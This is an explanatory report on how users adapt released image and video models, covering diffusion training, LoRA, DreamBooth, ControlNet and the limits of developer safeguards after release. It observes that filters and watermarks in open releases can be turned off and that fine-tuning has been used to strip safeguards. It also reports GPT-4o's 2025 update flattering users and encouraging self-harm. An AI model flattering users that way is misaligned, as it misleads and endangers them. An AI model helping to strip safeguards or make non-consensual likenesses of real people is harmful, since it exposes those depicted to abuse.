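# How users adapt and steer released generative models, and what control remains after release

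## What does a user receive when a generative model is released?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video or sound after being trained on a large collection of examples. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model with a modest amount of code. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model as a service, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, whether or not the developer also shares the training data and the code.

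Stable Diffusion, a capable model that turns text descriptions into images, was released with its weights in August 2022. Since then, people outside the developing organisation have been retraining such models on their own material, adjusting their internals and sharing the results. How much the developer or anyone else can still influence what happens after that depends partly on what the released files contain and what they leave out.

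### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It generates an image by repeatedly removing noise, guided by a text prompt. Its early versions have three parts, and most later systems keep this structure but replace one or more parts.

The text encoder comes first. This network splits the prompt into short pieces and converts them into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the prompt's meaning for the rest of the model to use. Stable Diffusion's encoder came ready-made from CLIP, a system that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions.

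The software then draws a block of random numbers, the noise. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Stable Diffusion's block for that image has 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, which is one forty-eighth as many. The block belongs to the model's latent space, the space of internal number vectors in which a model represents what it generates. Working in this compressed space rather than on pixels is a large part of why the model fits on a home computer.

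The next component is the denoising network, which does most of the computation. At each step it takes in the current block, a number for how much noise remains, and the vectors from the text encoder, and predicts which part of the block is noise. The software subtracts a portion of that prediction and runs the network again on the result, typically a few dozen times. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which each position in the block draws on the prompt vectors most relevant to it. The software usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. An adjustable setting determines how strong this exaggeration is, and therefore how closely the picture follows the text.

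After the last step, the decoder expands the cleaned block into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses images into latent space and the other restores them. The compressing network is needed for training and for editing existing pictures.

Training runs this process in the other direction. The developer compresses a captioned image into latent space, mixes in a random amount of noise, and has the denoising network guess what the noise was. The objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

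L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖² ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, the error that training reduces. The noise the developer added is ε, a block of random numbers drawn from a normal (bell-curve) distribution. The step t sets the strength of the noise, and zₜ is the noisy block, a weighted sum of the clean compressed image and ε, with more weight on ε as t grows. The caption's vectors are c, and f is the network's prediction of the noise from zₜ, t and c. The double bars with the exponent give the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, summed over every number in the block, and E is the average over training images, noise samples and steps.

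The formula for the training objective does not depend on what a picture shows, so a user can continue training the network on twenty photographs with the same objective that was used to train it on billions of captioned images.

The first Stable Diffusion versions used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the block and enlarges it again, while version 3 and most of its successors use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Many newer models also use flow matching, which the University of Virginia's *Image generation guide* (2026) describes as a mathematically cleaner variant of diffusion. The network learns straight paths from noise to image, so it needs fewer steps. It is trained to predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise alone, but the error is still a squared difference. HiDream-O1-Image, an open model from May 2026, runs its diffusion on raw pixels instead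 of in a latent space, according to WaveSpeedAI's vendor blog post *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev* (2026).

### What is in the download

These parts are stored as files. The download page for Lightricks' *LTX-2.5*, a current open video model, lists one file per component. The components are a denoising transformer with 22 billion parameters, a text encoder that is an adapted 12-billion-parameter language model, a video decoder and a sound decoder. Users can choose between a video decoder with better detail and a faster one. The transformer also comes in two main forms. The full version is for people who want to train it further, and the developer has trained the distilled version to reach a comparable result in only eight steps.

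A hobbyist can afford the hardware these files need. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), in which the German company Black Forest Labs announces its latest open image model, reports that the image generator has 5.6 billion parameters. They take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 5.6 gigabytes at one byte, with some loss of precision. The company says the model needs a consumer graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory and produces a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds on a mid-range card. By contrast, training the original Stable Diffusion, which is small by present standards, took 150,000 hours of processor time and about $600,000. A person who downloads a model gets the trained weights without having to repeat that expense.

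### Levels of access

Publishing the weights is one of several ways to let people use a model. The table lists the main ones. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another.

| Level of access | What the user has | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app | The outputs | Enter prompts, upload images, change the settings on offer |
| API | A key to the developer's servers | Generate in bulk from other software and build products on the model |
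| Fine-tuning API | A key, and a customised model that stays on the developer's servers | Submit training examples and use the result, without seeing the weights |
| Open weights | The weights, usually with code to run them | Run the model offline, retrain it, edit its internal workings, share copies |
| Full open source | The weights, the training code, and the data or a full account of it | Examine what went into the model and repeat or alter the training from the start |

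When a developer offers a model through a website or an API, it sees users' requests and decides which ones to serve. Shimizu (2026), in *映画制作の実用ツールとしてみた動画生成*, an essay on video generation for film-making, complains that ByteDance's closed video model Seedance 2.5 refuses requests for realistic people, even invented ones, because the person might be real. A customer who finds this rule too strict can only use another service. The developer can also reverse an update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how OpenAI updated its chat model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it has published and which had over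 three million downloads a month when they wrote.

A fine-tuning API falls in between. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. The developer does this on the user's behalf, so it can inspect the examples first. But Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem, and they cite several experiments in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API.

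After a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer takes part in each use. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video model H3, offers its API worldwide but withholds the standard open-weight licence from users in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. It explains that it runs the API's servers and can enforce protections for minors, copyright measures and content controls there, whereas users with the open weights deploy, modify and distribute the model on their own. This independence also lets users make useful changes quickly. Shimizu's computer at first needed about 15 minutes to generate a five-second H3 clip, but within a week of the release, other users had published a small add-on file that cut the time to about five minutes.

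Models described as "open" are often not fully open source. Lightricks (2026) called LTX-2, the predecessor of the video model above, "truly open" and published its training code alongside the weights, but its list of what the release includes does not mention the training data. For FLUX 3, the family that includes FLUX 3 Image Klein, Black Forest Labs (2026) has issued a summary of the training data, but it describes public repositories and specialised collections only in general terms and gives one dataset as an example, which is too little information to rebuild the model. The team behind PRX, a text-to-image model, aimed to be more open. In Hugging Face's *We're open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it* (2025), the team promises a series of posts on how it trained the model, including what failed.

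A developer can offer different levels of access to different models, or to parts of the same model. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana* describes a family whose Pro and Flex versions run only as hosted services, whose Dev version has downloadable weights with restrictions on commercial use, and whose autoencoder is fully open source. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*, MiniMax withheld H3's module for high-resolution output and another that turns prompts and reference material into a structured form. People who run H3 at home therefore get lower resolution than the company's own customers and have to prepare their prompts themselves. Casper and colleagues also discuss running some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. They do not count this as an open-weight release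 because the user cannot run the whole model alone.

### Where safeguards can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful outputs. For image models, the most pressing harms are child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material, and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. A developer can address these harms in the training data, in the weights, or with separate filters around the model. FLUX.2 klein, a group of small open image models from early 2026, has safeguards of all three kinds. *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs' download page for one of these models, describes each in some detail.

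The company filtered several categories of sexual content out of the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known abuse material. The reasoning is that a model that has seen few such images is less able to produce them on request. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this first phase of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

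Safeguards in the weights come from additional training. Black Forest Labs fine-tuned its FLUX.2 models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, so that they do not produce forbidden images from a prompt or an uploaded photograph. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes a test in which Cinder, an outside firm, used about 3,800 prompts to try to obtain abusive images from these models and several competitors, and human reviewers classified the results. The additional training had removed between 77 and 98 percent of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models. Although an outside firm did the testing, these are a developer's figures about its own product. They also apply to the models as shipped, and the company acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how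 the safeguards hold up when someone modifies the weights.

Filters are programs separate from the model. Some check the prompt or uploaded image before generation, and others check the finished picture. Black Forest Labs may apply several at once on its hosted services, including some from other companies. It also supplies filters with its downloadable models. The licence for the larger 9-billion-parameter models requires filters or manual review, while the company only encourages them for the 4-billion-parameter models.

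The model runs with or without the filters, so anyone who has the files can turn them off. Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable. A licence can oblige a business to keep the filters on, but it does not technically prevent anyone from disabling them. The example watermark for FLUX.2 klein can be disabled in much the same way, because it is part of the code that runs the model and not of the weights. The company also claims that ordinary moderation in deployment can nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities. That may well be true of a commercial service that applies moderation, but it offers no protection against a user who runs the model without it.

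Every copy of a model includes the safeguards built into its weights, and a user has to modify the model to remove them. The effort this takes varies between methods and has to be measured by experiment. Users cannot change the data that the base model (the model as its developer released it) learned from, but they can train the model further on images of their own choosing. A developer that discovers a mistake in any of these safeguards can publish a corrected version, but it cannot replace the copies already on other people's machines.

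### Open image and video models since 2022

Before Stable Diffusion, the best-known image generators, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E, were available only as online services. Stable Diffusion grew out of latent diffusion research at LMU Munich, with Runway and Stability AI as partners, and its image network had just 860 million parameters. Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023 with sharper output, and version 3.5 in October 2024. By then some of the original researchers had left to found Black Forest Labs, which launched in August 2024 with its FLUX.1 model (movetheneedle.news, *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation*, 2026).

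FLUX.2 came out in November 2025, followed two months later by the small klein models, which The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* describes as suited to ordinary gaming graphics cards. By then, open models were competing directly with closed ones. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* presents a model from the Chinese company Alibaba as an answer to a Google system that customers could use only through Google. FLUX 3 Image Klein came out on 15 October 2026. In internal tests by its developer, Black Forest Labs, it ranked first, ahead of two larger open models, Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2.

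A developer that releases the weights of one version may not release those of the next. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reports that Ideogram, another image company, published the weights of version 4.0, but by October 2026 Black Forest Labs was listing Ideogram's version 4.5 among the closed models in its comparison. Shimizu describes how Alibaba's Wan 2.2 was long the leading open video model, and how the company then lost the community's trust by announcing later versions without releasing their weights. Users moved to Lightricks' LTX-2.3, which could also generate sound and came with tools for training it on new footage.

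MiniMax's H3, with 33 billion parameters, was available for download by early August 2026 and became the first open model to top one of the video rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems. ComfyUI Wiki's *LTX-2.5* (2026) reported on Lightricks' successor model on 11 August. On 29 October, Pika Labs published Pika-H3-Flex, its own further-trained version of MiniMax's H3, which generates a clip in six steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026).

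## How can a user teach a released model a new subject or style?

Someone who wants a downloaded open image model to make pictures of their own dog has to provide photographs. The prompt "a dog on a beach" produces an arbitrary dog, and a longer description does not help much because many dogs still fit it. The user can use the photographs to find a new vector for the prompt, retrain the model's weights, or train a small add-on file. Recent models also accept a photograph as part of the prompt. Most of these methods also work for a drawing style. They differ in how much computation they need, how closely the result resembles the dog, and how much they damage the model's existing abilities.

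### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which changes none of the model's weights. The first stage of the text encoder is a table that holds a vector for each word or word fragment. The user adds an invented word, written S*, to this table, and training finds a vector for it.

The vector starts as a copy of the one for an ordinary word such as "dog". Training then follows the procedure described earlier, using three to five photographs and neutral prompts such as "a photo of S*", but each step adjusts this vector instead of the weights. In the same notation, the method looks for

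v* = arg min over v of E[ ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c(v); θ)‖² ]

where c(v) stands for the prompt's vectors when the invented word has the vector v. Afterwards the user can write "an oil painting of S*" or "S* on the moon". To learn a style, the user supplies pictures that share a style instead of a subject, and the training prompts become "a painting in the style of S*".

The learned vector is small, with 768 numbers in the first Stable Diffusion versions, but it produced better likenesses than prompts with written descriptions. Gal and colleagues had paid people to write these descriptions, using up to 30 words for each object. The method often captures an object's general character but misses its exact shape. A prompt with two learned words could combine them, for instance by drawing one object in the style of another, but failed to place two objects side by side. The team suspects this failure occurred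 because every training picture showed only one subject.

Vectors far from those of ordinary words reproduced the object better, but the model then followed the rest of the prompt less well. A user can adjust this trade-off by changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the vector.

### DreamBooth

In the same month, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) described a method that retrains the model's weights. The user again needs three to five photographs and labels each "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare fragment of text that has little existing meaning in the model. An ordinary word such as "special" works less well because training first has to undo the meaning it already has.

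The class word "dog" matters just as much, because it connects the new subject to what the model has already learned about dogs, such as how they look from behind or lying down. The user therefore need not supply photographs of every pose. To test this, Ruiz and colleagues used vectors from DINO, an image-recognition network, to measure how similar the generated pictures were to the real ones (identical pictures would score 1). The average score was 0.744 with the correct class word, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they labelled a backpack as a "can", it sometimes came out cylindrical.

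Retraining the whole network on a handful of pictures causes two problems. The model may overfit, which means that it reproduces the poses and backgrounds of the training photographs instead of learning the dog separately from them. It may also forget what other dogs look like, so that every prompt for "a dog" produces this one. DreamBooth counters both by having the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and training on these alongside the photographs:

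L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖² ] + λ E[ ‖ε′ − f(z′ₜ, t, c′; θ)‖² ]

The first term covers the user's photographs with the caption "a [V] dog". The second, with primed symbols, covers the generated pictures with the caption "a dog", so any change that turns all dogs into the user's dog increases it. Its weight, λ, was 1 in the experiments. Ruiz and colleagues write the loss in terms of the predicted picture instead of the predicted noise, which changes only how much each noise level counts.

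In training on 15 subjects, adding this term lowered the similarity between random members of the class and the specific subject from 0.664 to 0.493, so the model kept more of its general knowledge. It also slightly reduced the subject's own likeness, from 0.712 to 0.684.

DreamBooth did much better than textual inversion in a direct comparison on Stable Diffusion. Seventy-two people gave 1,800 answers about which method better reproduced the subject, and the majority favoured DreamBooth in 68 percent of cases and textual inversion in 22 percent. For following the prompt, the figures were 81 and 12 percent. The comparison comes from the DreamBooth paper itself, but the gap is wide and the automatic scores agree with it. DreamBooth still sometimes failed to produce unusual settings. It also changed a backpack's colour to suit its surroundings, and produced near-copies of the training photographs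 when prompts were close to the original scene.

The same procedure works for a person's face. Gal and colleagues had warned that personalised models could help someone forge pictures of private individuals, but judged that textual inversion preserved identity too poorly for this to be a concern. DreamBooth largely removed that weakness, and researchers at Oxford have since studied the deepfake variants that users made of real people.

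DreamBooth's practical drawback is that each new subject produces another full set of weights. At two bytes per parameter, each set takes up about 1.7 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion's image network and 24 gigabytes for a current model with 12 billion parameters.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids storing a full copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021), and the programmer Simo Ryu adapted it to Stable Diffusion in 2022.

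Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, and a layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many numbers as W. LoRA leaves W as it is and builds the change from two much thinner matrices, so that the layer's output h becomes

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. The user chooses a small value for r, called the rank, which limits the change to r independent directions. The constant α scales the change. With r = 16, α = 16 applies BA in full and α = 8 applies half of it. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first update. The software then adjusts only A and B to reduce the usual loss.

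For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, full fine-tuning changes 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, B and A have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together, which is about 1 percent of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank, so doubling the rank to 32 doubles the share to about 2 percent. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 change takes up 0.2 megabytes, compared with 19 megabytes for the full matrix.

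Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to train few numbers because they hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a new task requires changes in only a few directions, even though the weights use many. Their experiments on language tasks supported this. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, changes of rank one or two were sufficient for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. With rank 4 and changes to only some of the matrices, the file for one adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the training software stores running statistics only for the numbers it changes. The base model still has to fit in memory, so its size largely determines what hardware a LoRA user needs.

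### Sharing and combining adapters

A LoRA adapter is the file containing A and B for all the affected layers. Anyone can apply it to their own copy of the base model, which it needs in order to work. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. The user can also add the change to W and save the result, which runs exactly as fast as the original model. Subtracting the change recovers the original.

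Users of image models quickly began sharing such files in large numbers. *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) reported that users often uploaded thousands of new models to a single website in one week. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing stock of ready-made adapters on the hosting platforms Civitai and Hugging Face, for both image generators and language models that process images.

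Because each adapter is a change to the same weights, a user can add several together:

W′ = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂

Here ΔW₁ might encode the dog and ΔW₂ a watercolour style. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths, and users often adjust them. The editing service muapi, for example, accepts up to three adapters at a time and lets the customer set each factor between 0 and 4. W may also be a different model from the one the adapters were trained on, provided its matrices have the same dimensions. An adapter made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 can therefore work on the many variants of that model that other users have made.

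The two adapters can always be added together, but the picture may not contain both things as intended, because the dog adapter was trained without the watercolour adapter. When both are active, each adapter receives inputs that the other has already altered in earlier layers, and the two may change the same numbers in conflicting directions. Few researchers have measured how often this spoils the result. Yeh and colleagues say an evaluation should cover merging separately trained concepts, but they left it out of their own because the outcome depends so heavily on the wording of the prompt. Grimes and Harrison (2026), in *BLK-Assist*, mention a related fault called token bleeding, in which the features of one trained word appear where the prompt did not ask for them. A variant of LoRA called LoKr reduced it in their initial tests, though they give no figures.

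### The LyCORIS variants and the price of a close likeness

LoKr is part of LyCORIS, a free software library in which Yeh and colleagues collected alternatives to standard LoRA for Stable Diffusion. The library's two main additions are meant to avoid the limit that a low rank places on changes to the model's weights, without training more parameters.

LoHa builds two low-rank products and multiplies them entry by entry: ΔW = (B₁A₁) ⊙ (B₂A₂). If each product has rank r, the result can have rank up to r². For the 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, two products of rank 8 need the same 98,304 numbers as standard LoRA at rank 16, but the change can reach rank 64.

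LoKr uses a Kronecker product, which fills a large matrix with scaled copies of a smaller one. With the library's setting of 8, the same matrix becomes an 8 × 8 grid of tiles, each the same block of 384 × 384 numbers multiplied by its own factor. The block has 147,456 numbers and there are 64 factors, which together make up under 2 percent of the full matrix's size, yet the change can have full rank. The user can shrink the file further by splitting the block into two thin matrices, as in LoRA.

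The team compared these methods with LoRA and full fine-tuning by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,706 images of characters, scenes, stuffed toys and styles. They ran each of 26 combinations of method and settings three times and saved the model at three stages of every run, which gave 234 models. They generated 14,900 pictures with each model and scored them automatically for likeness to the training images, agreement with the prompt, and variety.

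Full fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates gave the closest likeness, followed by LoKr, LoRA, LoHa and full fine-tuning at one fifth of that rate. The order for variety was the reverse. Full fine-tuning ranked first or last depending on the learning rate, which suggests that much of the apparent difference between methods comes from how hard the user trains the model. LoHa reproduced the subjects less closely than LoRA with a similar number of trained parameters, although its higher rank should in theory be an advantage. The team calls its ranking tentative and recommends LoHa for several simple concepts and LoKr for a single complex one.

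Longer training generally made the pictures look more like the subject, but they followed the prompt less closely, varied less and lost more of the base model's style. With very few images, the likeness eventually got worse too. For the scenes and toys, which had between 4 and 12 images per class, nearly all the models were overtrained by the second of the three saved stages. A person with five photographs of a dog has similarly few images and has to stop training early. Restricting the training to the attention layers can limit this damage, but in one example a model trained this way failed to learn a character's uniform.

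### ControlNet for poses and outlines

None of these methods gives the user much control over where things appear. A prompt can ask for the dog to sit on the left with its head turned, but getting an exact posture from words alone takes many attempts. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, an add-on network that lets the user supply a second image as a guide. The guide can be an outline, a rough sketch, a stick figure showing a human pose, or a depth map, in which brightness shows how far away each point is.

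ControlNet freezes the original model and makes a trainable copy of its first half, the part of the U-Net that shrinks the block of numbers. The guide image goes into the copy, and the copy's output is added to the frozen model's internal values. For a single part of the network, the calculation is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F(x + Z₁(g); Θ′) )

F(x; Θ) is what the frozen part alone produces from the input x. g is the guide image converted into numbers, and Θ′ stands for the weights of the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. The second half of the formula is therefore zero when training starts, as BA is in LoRA, and the model still makes good pictures. When the team replaced these layers with ordinary randomly initialised ones, performance fell to about the level of a much smaller add-on network. They took this as a sign that the early noise had ruined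 the copy.

A ControlNet needs far more data than an adapter for one dog, because it has to learn a general rule that connects any outline to a matching picture. The team trained one for depth maps with 200,000 images in five days on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 3090 Ti. Stability AI had used more than 12 million images and thousands of hours on data-centre processors to train its depth-guided version of Stable Diffusion 2. Twelve people who had studied examples from both models could barely tell which one had made a picture. Their average precision was 0.52, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A ControlNet trained on 1,000 images could still produce a recognisable lion.

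Users do not have to repeat this work for every subject. A published ControlNet for outlines works with other variants of the same base model, and a user can apply two ControlNets at once, such as one for pose and one for depth, by adding their outputs. Users can also combine a ControlNet with an adapter, so that the LoRA sets the dog's appearance and the ControlNet sets its position. The approach has carried over to newer models. DiffSynth-Studio's *Qwen Image* documentation lists add-ons for outlines, depth and filling in missing areas for a model released in 2025.

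### Reference images in the prompt

Editing models have made some of this training unnecessary. The user uploads a photograph of the dog and writes "this dog is now asleep on a sofa", and the model draws the new scene without changing its weights. IP-Adapter, an earlier add-on network, could also take a subject from one picture in this way. According to *TRACE-Bench* (2026), a study of such systems, newer models can process text and several pictures together.

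*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model uses a reference photograph to generate a new picture. The autoencoder compresses the photograph into a sequence of vectors, which the software appends to the noisy vectors of the new picture. Each vector has a position label that includes a number to distinguish the reference from the new picture. At every denoising step, the attention layers let each part of the new picture draw on any part of the reference. At the end, the software decodes only the new picture.

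An image model can copy a new subject from a single picture without retraining, much as a language model can follow a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. For this, the developer must first have trained the model on pairs of related images. Batifol and colleagues started from a finished text-to-image model and collected millions of such pairs.

The choice of pairs affects what the model learns. If the dog in the reference always has the same pose and background as in the target picture, the model can succeed by pasting it in. *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization* (2026) tries to prevent this "copy-paste effect" by using another editing model to change the background, and where necessary the pose, of the subjects in its reference images. This is the same problem as overfitting in DreamBooth, except that here the developer has to solve it.

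Batifol and colleagues tested Kontext on 1,026 editing tasks they assembled from 108 images. In 193 of those tasks, the model had to keep a character or object recognisable in a new setting. Human raters put Kontext first in that category, and tests with a face-recognition network also showed that it changed faces less than its competitors did. It came second to a closed model from Runway at copying a style. The developer ran these tests itself, and the leading scores for characters belong to the hosted versions, pro and max. Kontext was compared with other editing systems, so the results do not show whether one reference photograph produces as good a likeness as an adapter trained on the same subject.

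Later models accept more reference images. Black Forest Labs announced in *FLUX.2* (2025) support for up to ten at once, and published the weights of a version with 32 billion parameters. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open model from September 2025, takes up to three. RunComfy, which sells access to image tools, gives the example of combining a person, a garment and a pose, which covers part of what ControlNet does. Users can also combine reference images with adapters. The muapi service that combines three adapters accepts three reference images in the same request, so a user could take the dog from a photograph and the style from an adapter.

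### What each method costs

The table lists what each method's developers reported. The times come from different models and machines, so they show the scale of the effort, not which method is fastest.

| Method | Pictures needed | Training by the user | What the user keeps | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, Gal and colleagues | 3–5 | 5,000 steps, about two hours on two V100 data-centre cards | One vector | Weak on exact shapes |
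| DreamBooth, Ruiz and colleagues | 3–5, plus about 1,000 that the model generates | About 1,000 steps, five minutes on one A100 data-centre card | A full copy of the model | Preferred to textual inversion in 68 percent of cases |
| LoRA for a drawing style, Grimes and Harrison | 100 | 4,000–8,000 steps on a professional workstation | An adapter | Judged by eye, without measurements |
| ControlNet for depth, Zhang and colleagues | 200,000 | Five days on one consumer card | A trained copy of part of the network | Controls layout, not identity |
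| Reference image, Batifol and colleagues | 1 | None; 3–5 seconds per picture | Nothing | First among editing models for characters |

Training fewer numbers does not necessarily take less time. Textual inversion adjusts a single vector, which saves storage, but at every step the software still has to run the whole model and trace the error back through it.

The LoRA figures come from the most recent of these projects, in which Grimes and Harrison built a drawing assistant from one artist's work, with his participation. They trained a rank-32 adapter for FLUX.1-dev, an open model, on 75 complete drawings and 25 close-ups. Much of the effort went into preparation. They tried many ratios of complete drawings to close-ups and repeatedly revised the captions, and a person reviewed the results at every stage. Yeh and colleagues had likewise found that a bare caption such as "a photo of [V]" can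 produce worse models.

Larger base models have raised the hardware requirements since 2022. Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters, which take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Qwen Image Quickstart*, a guide to training LoRA adapters for it, gives 24 gigabytes of graphics memory as the minimum, with heavy compression, and strongly recommends 40 or more. *Qwen Image Models Training*, a post promoting a video tutorial, claims that 6 gigabytes are enough even for full fine-tuning, but offers no measurements. Training with so little memory would probably require keeping most of the model outside the graphics card and be much slower.

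Renting a suitable machine for either LoRA or DreamBooth is cheap. In October 2026, Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics processors, charged $0.35 an hour for a card with 48 gigabytes of memory and $1.09 for an A100. At those rates, ten hours of LoRA training on the 48-gigabyte card would cost $3.50, and five minutes of DreamBooth training on an A100 would cost about nine cents.

With a reference image, the user only has to run the model, but the model may be large. The 32 billion parameters of the open FLUX.2 version need 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, not counting the text encoder. The chip maker NVIDIA says a lower-precision version reduces the memory requirement by 40 percent. In its *FLUX.2* code repository, Black Forest Labs advertises that the much smaller klein models of January 2026 generate images in less than a second on consumer graphics cards.

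A small number of pictures can be enough to teach a model a style. Gal and colleagues learned recognisable styles from a small set of images, and Kontext can take a style from one. Grimes and Harrison argue that few people have enough high-quality images of another artist's work to copy the style without consent, but their own adapter needed only 100 pictures, and many professional artists show at least that many online.

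## How can a user steer a model through its latent space?

A user who has taught a model to draw their dog may like one of the pictures but want the light a little dimmer or the dog a few years older. Rewriting the prompt is clumsy because a small change in wording can alter the whole composition, and words give only coarse control over how much older the dog looks. With steering, the user instead moves the model's internal vectors, or its weights, along a chosen direction and sets the distance with a single number.

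This works because the latent space of a trained image model tends to be orderly. If moving one face's vector in a certain direction makes that face look older, moving another face's vector in the same direction usually does the same. Researchers worked this out in detail on an earlier kind of image generator, and most later methods reuse their ideas.

### Finding directions in GANs

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, were the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN turns a random vector called the latent code, typically 512 numbers, into a picture in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to make pictures that are harder to distinguish. The latent code determines what the picture shows.

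One way to find a direction is to use labels. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with an existing GAN and had a separate classifier score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and used 70 percent of these to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of latent codes. In two dimensions such a boundary is a line, and in 512 it is a hyperplane. The direction for the attribute is the vector n, of length 1, at right angles to the boundary. To edit a face with latent code z, the user computes

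z′ = z + αn

and has the GAN draw the picture for z′. The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses it. The product n·z, the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied pair by pair, shows how far a code lies from the boundary and on which side.

Suppose that latent codes had only two numbers, and that the direction for age was n = (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A face with the code z = (1, −2) has the score

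n·z = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0

which puts it on the young side of the boundary. With α = 1.5, the new code is

z′ = (1 + 1.5 × 0.6, −2 + 1.5 × 0.8) = (1.9, −0.8)

and its score is 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.5. The face has crossed to the old side. The score rose by exactly α, as it always does when n has length 1.

The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the two groups. On 6,000 clear-cut faces not used to fit the boundaries, they classified between 95.6 percent (eyeglasses) and 100 percent (pose) correctly. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy was lower, ranging from 75.3 percent for age to 90.3 percent for pose. Some of the drop may be because many of those faces are ambiguous and the classifier that labeled them makes mistakes. Even so, a flat boundary is only an approximation, and it fits some attributes better than others.

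To edit a real photograph, the user first has to find a latent code that reproduces it, which was often the weakest step. Shen and colleagues tried this with two GANs. With one, the reconstructed face did not look much like the person in the photograph, although the edits still worked on it. The other, StyleGAN, produced a much closer likeness.

Labels limit the user to attributes that somebody has thought of and built a classifier for. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) found directions without labels by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a large set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. StyleGAN first converts each random code into a second, better-organised one, so they applied PCA to a million of these second codes, which took about two minutes on a high-end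 desktop computer. BigGAN has no second code, so they applied PCA to the values inside an early layer and mapped the resulting directions back to the input, which took about an hour and a half.

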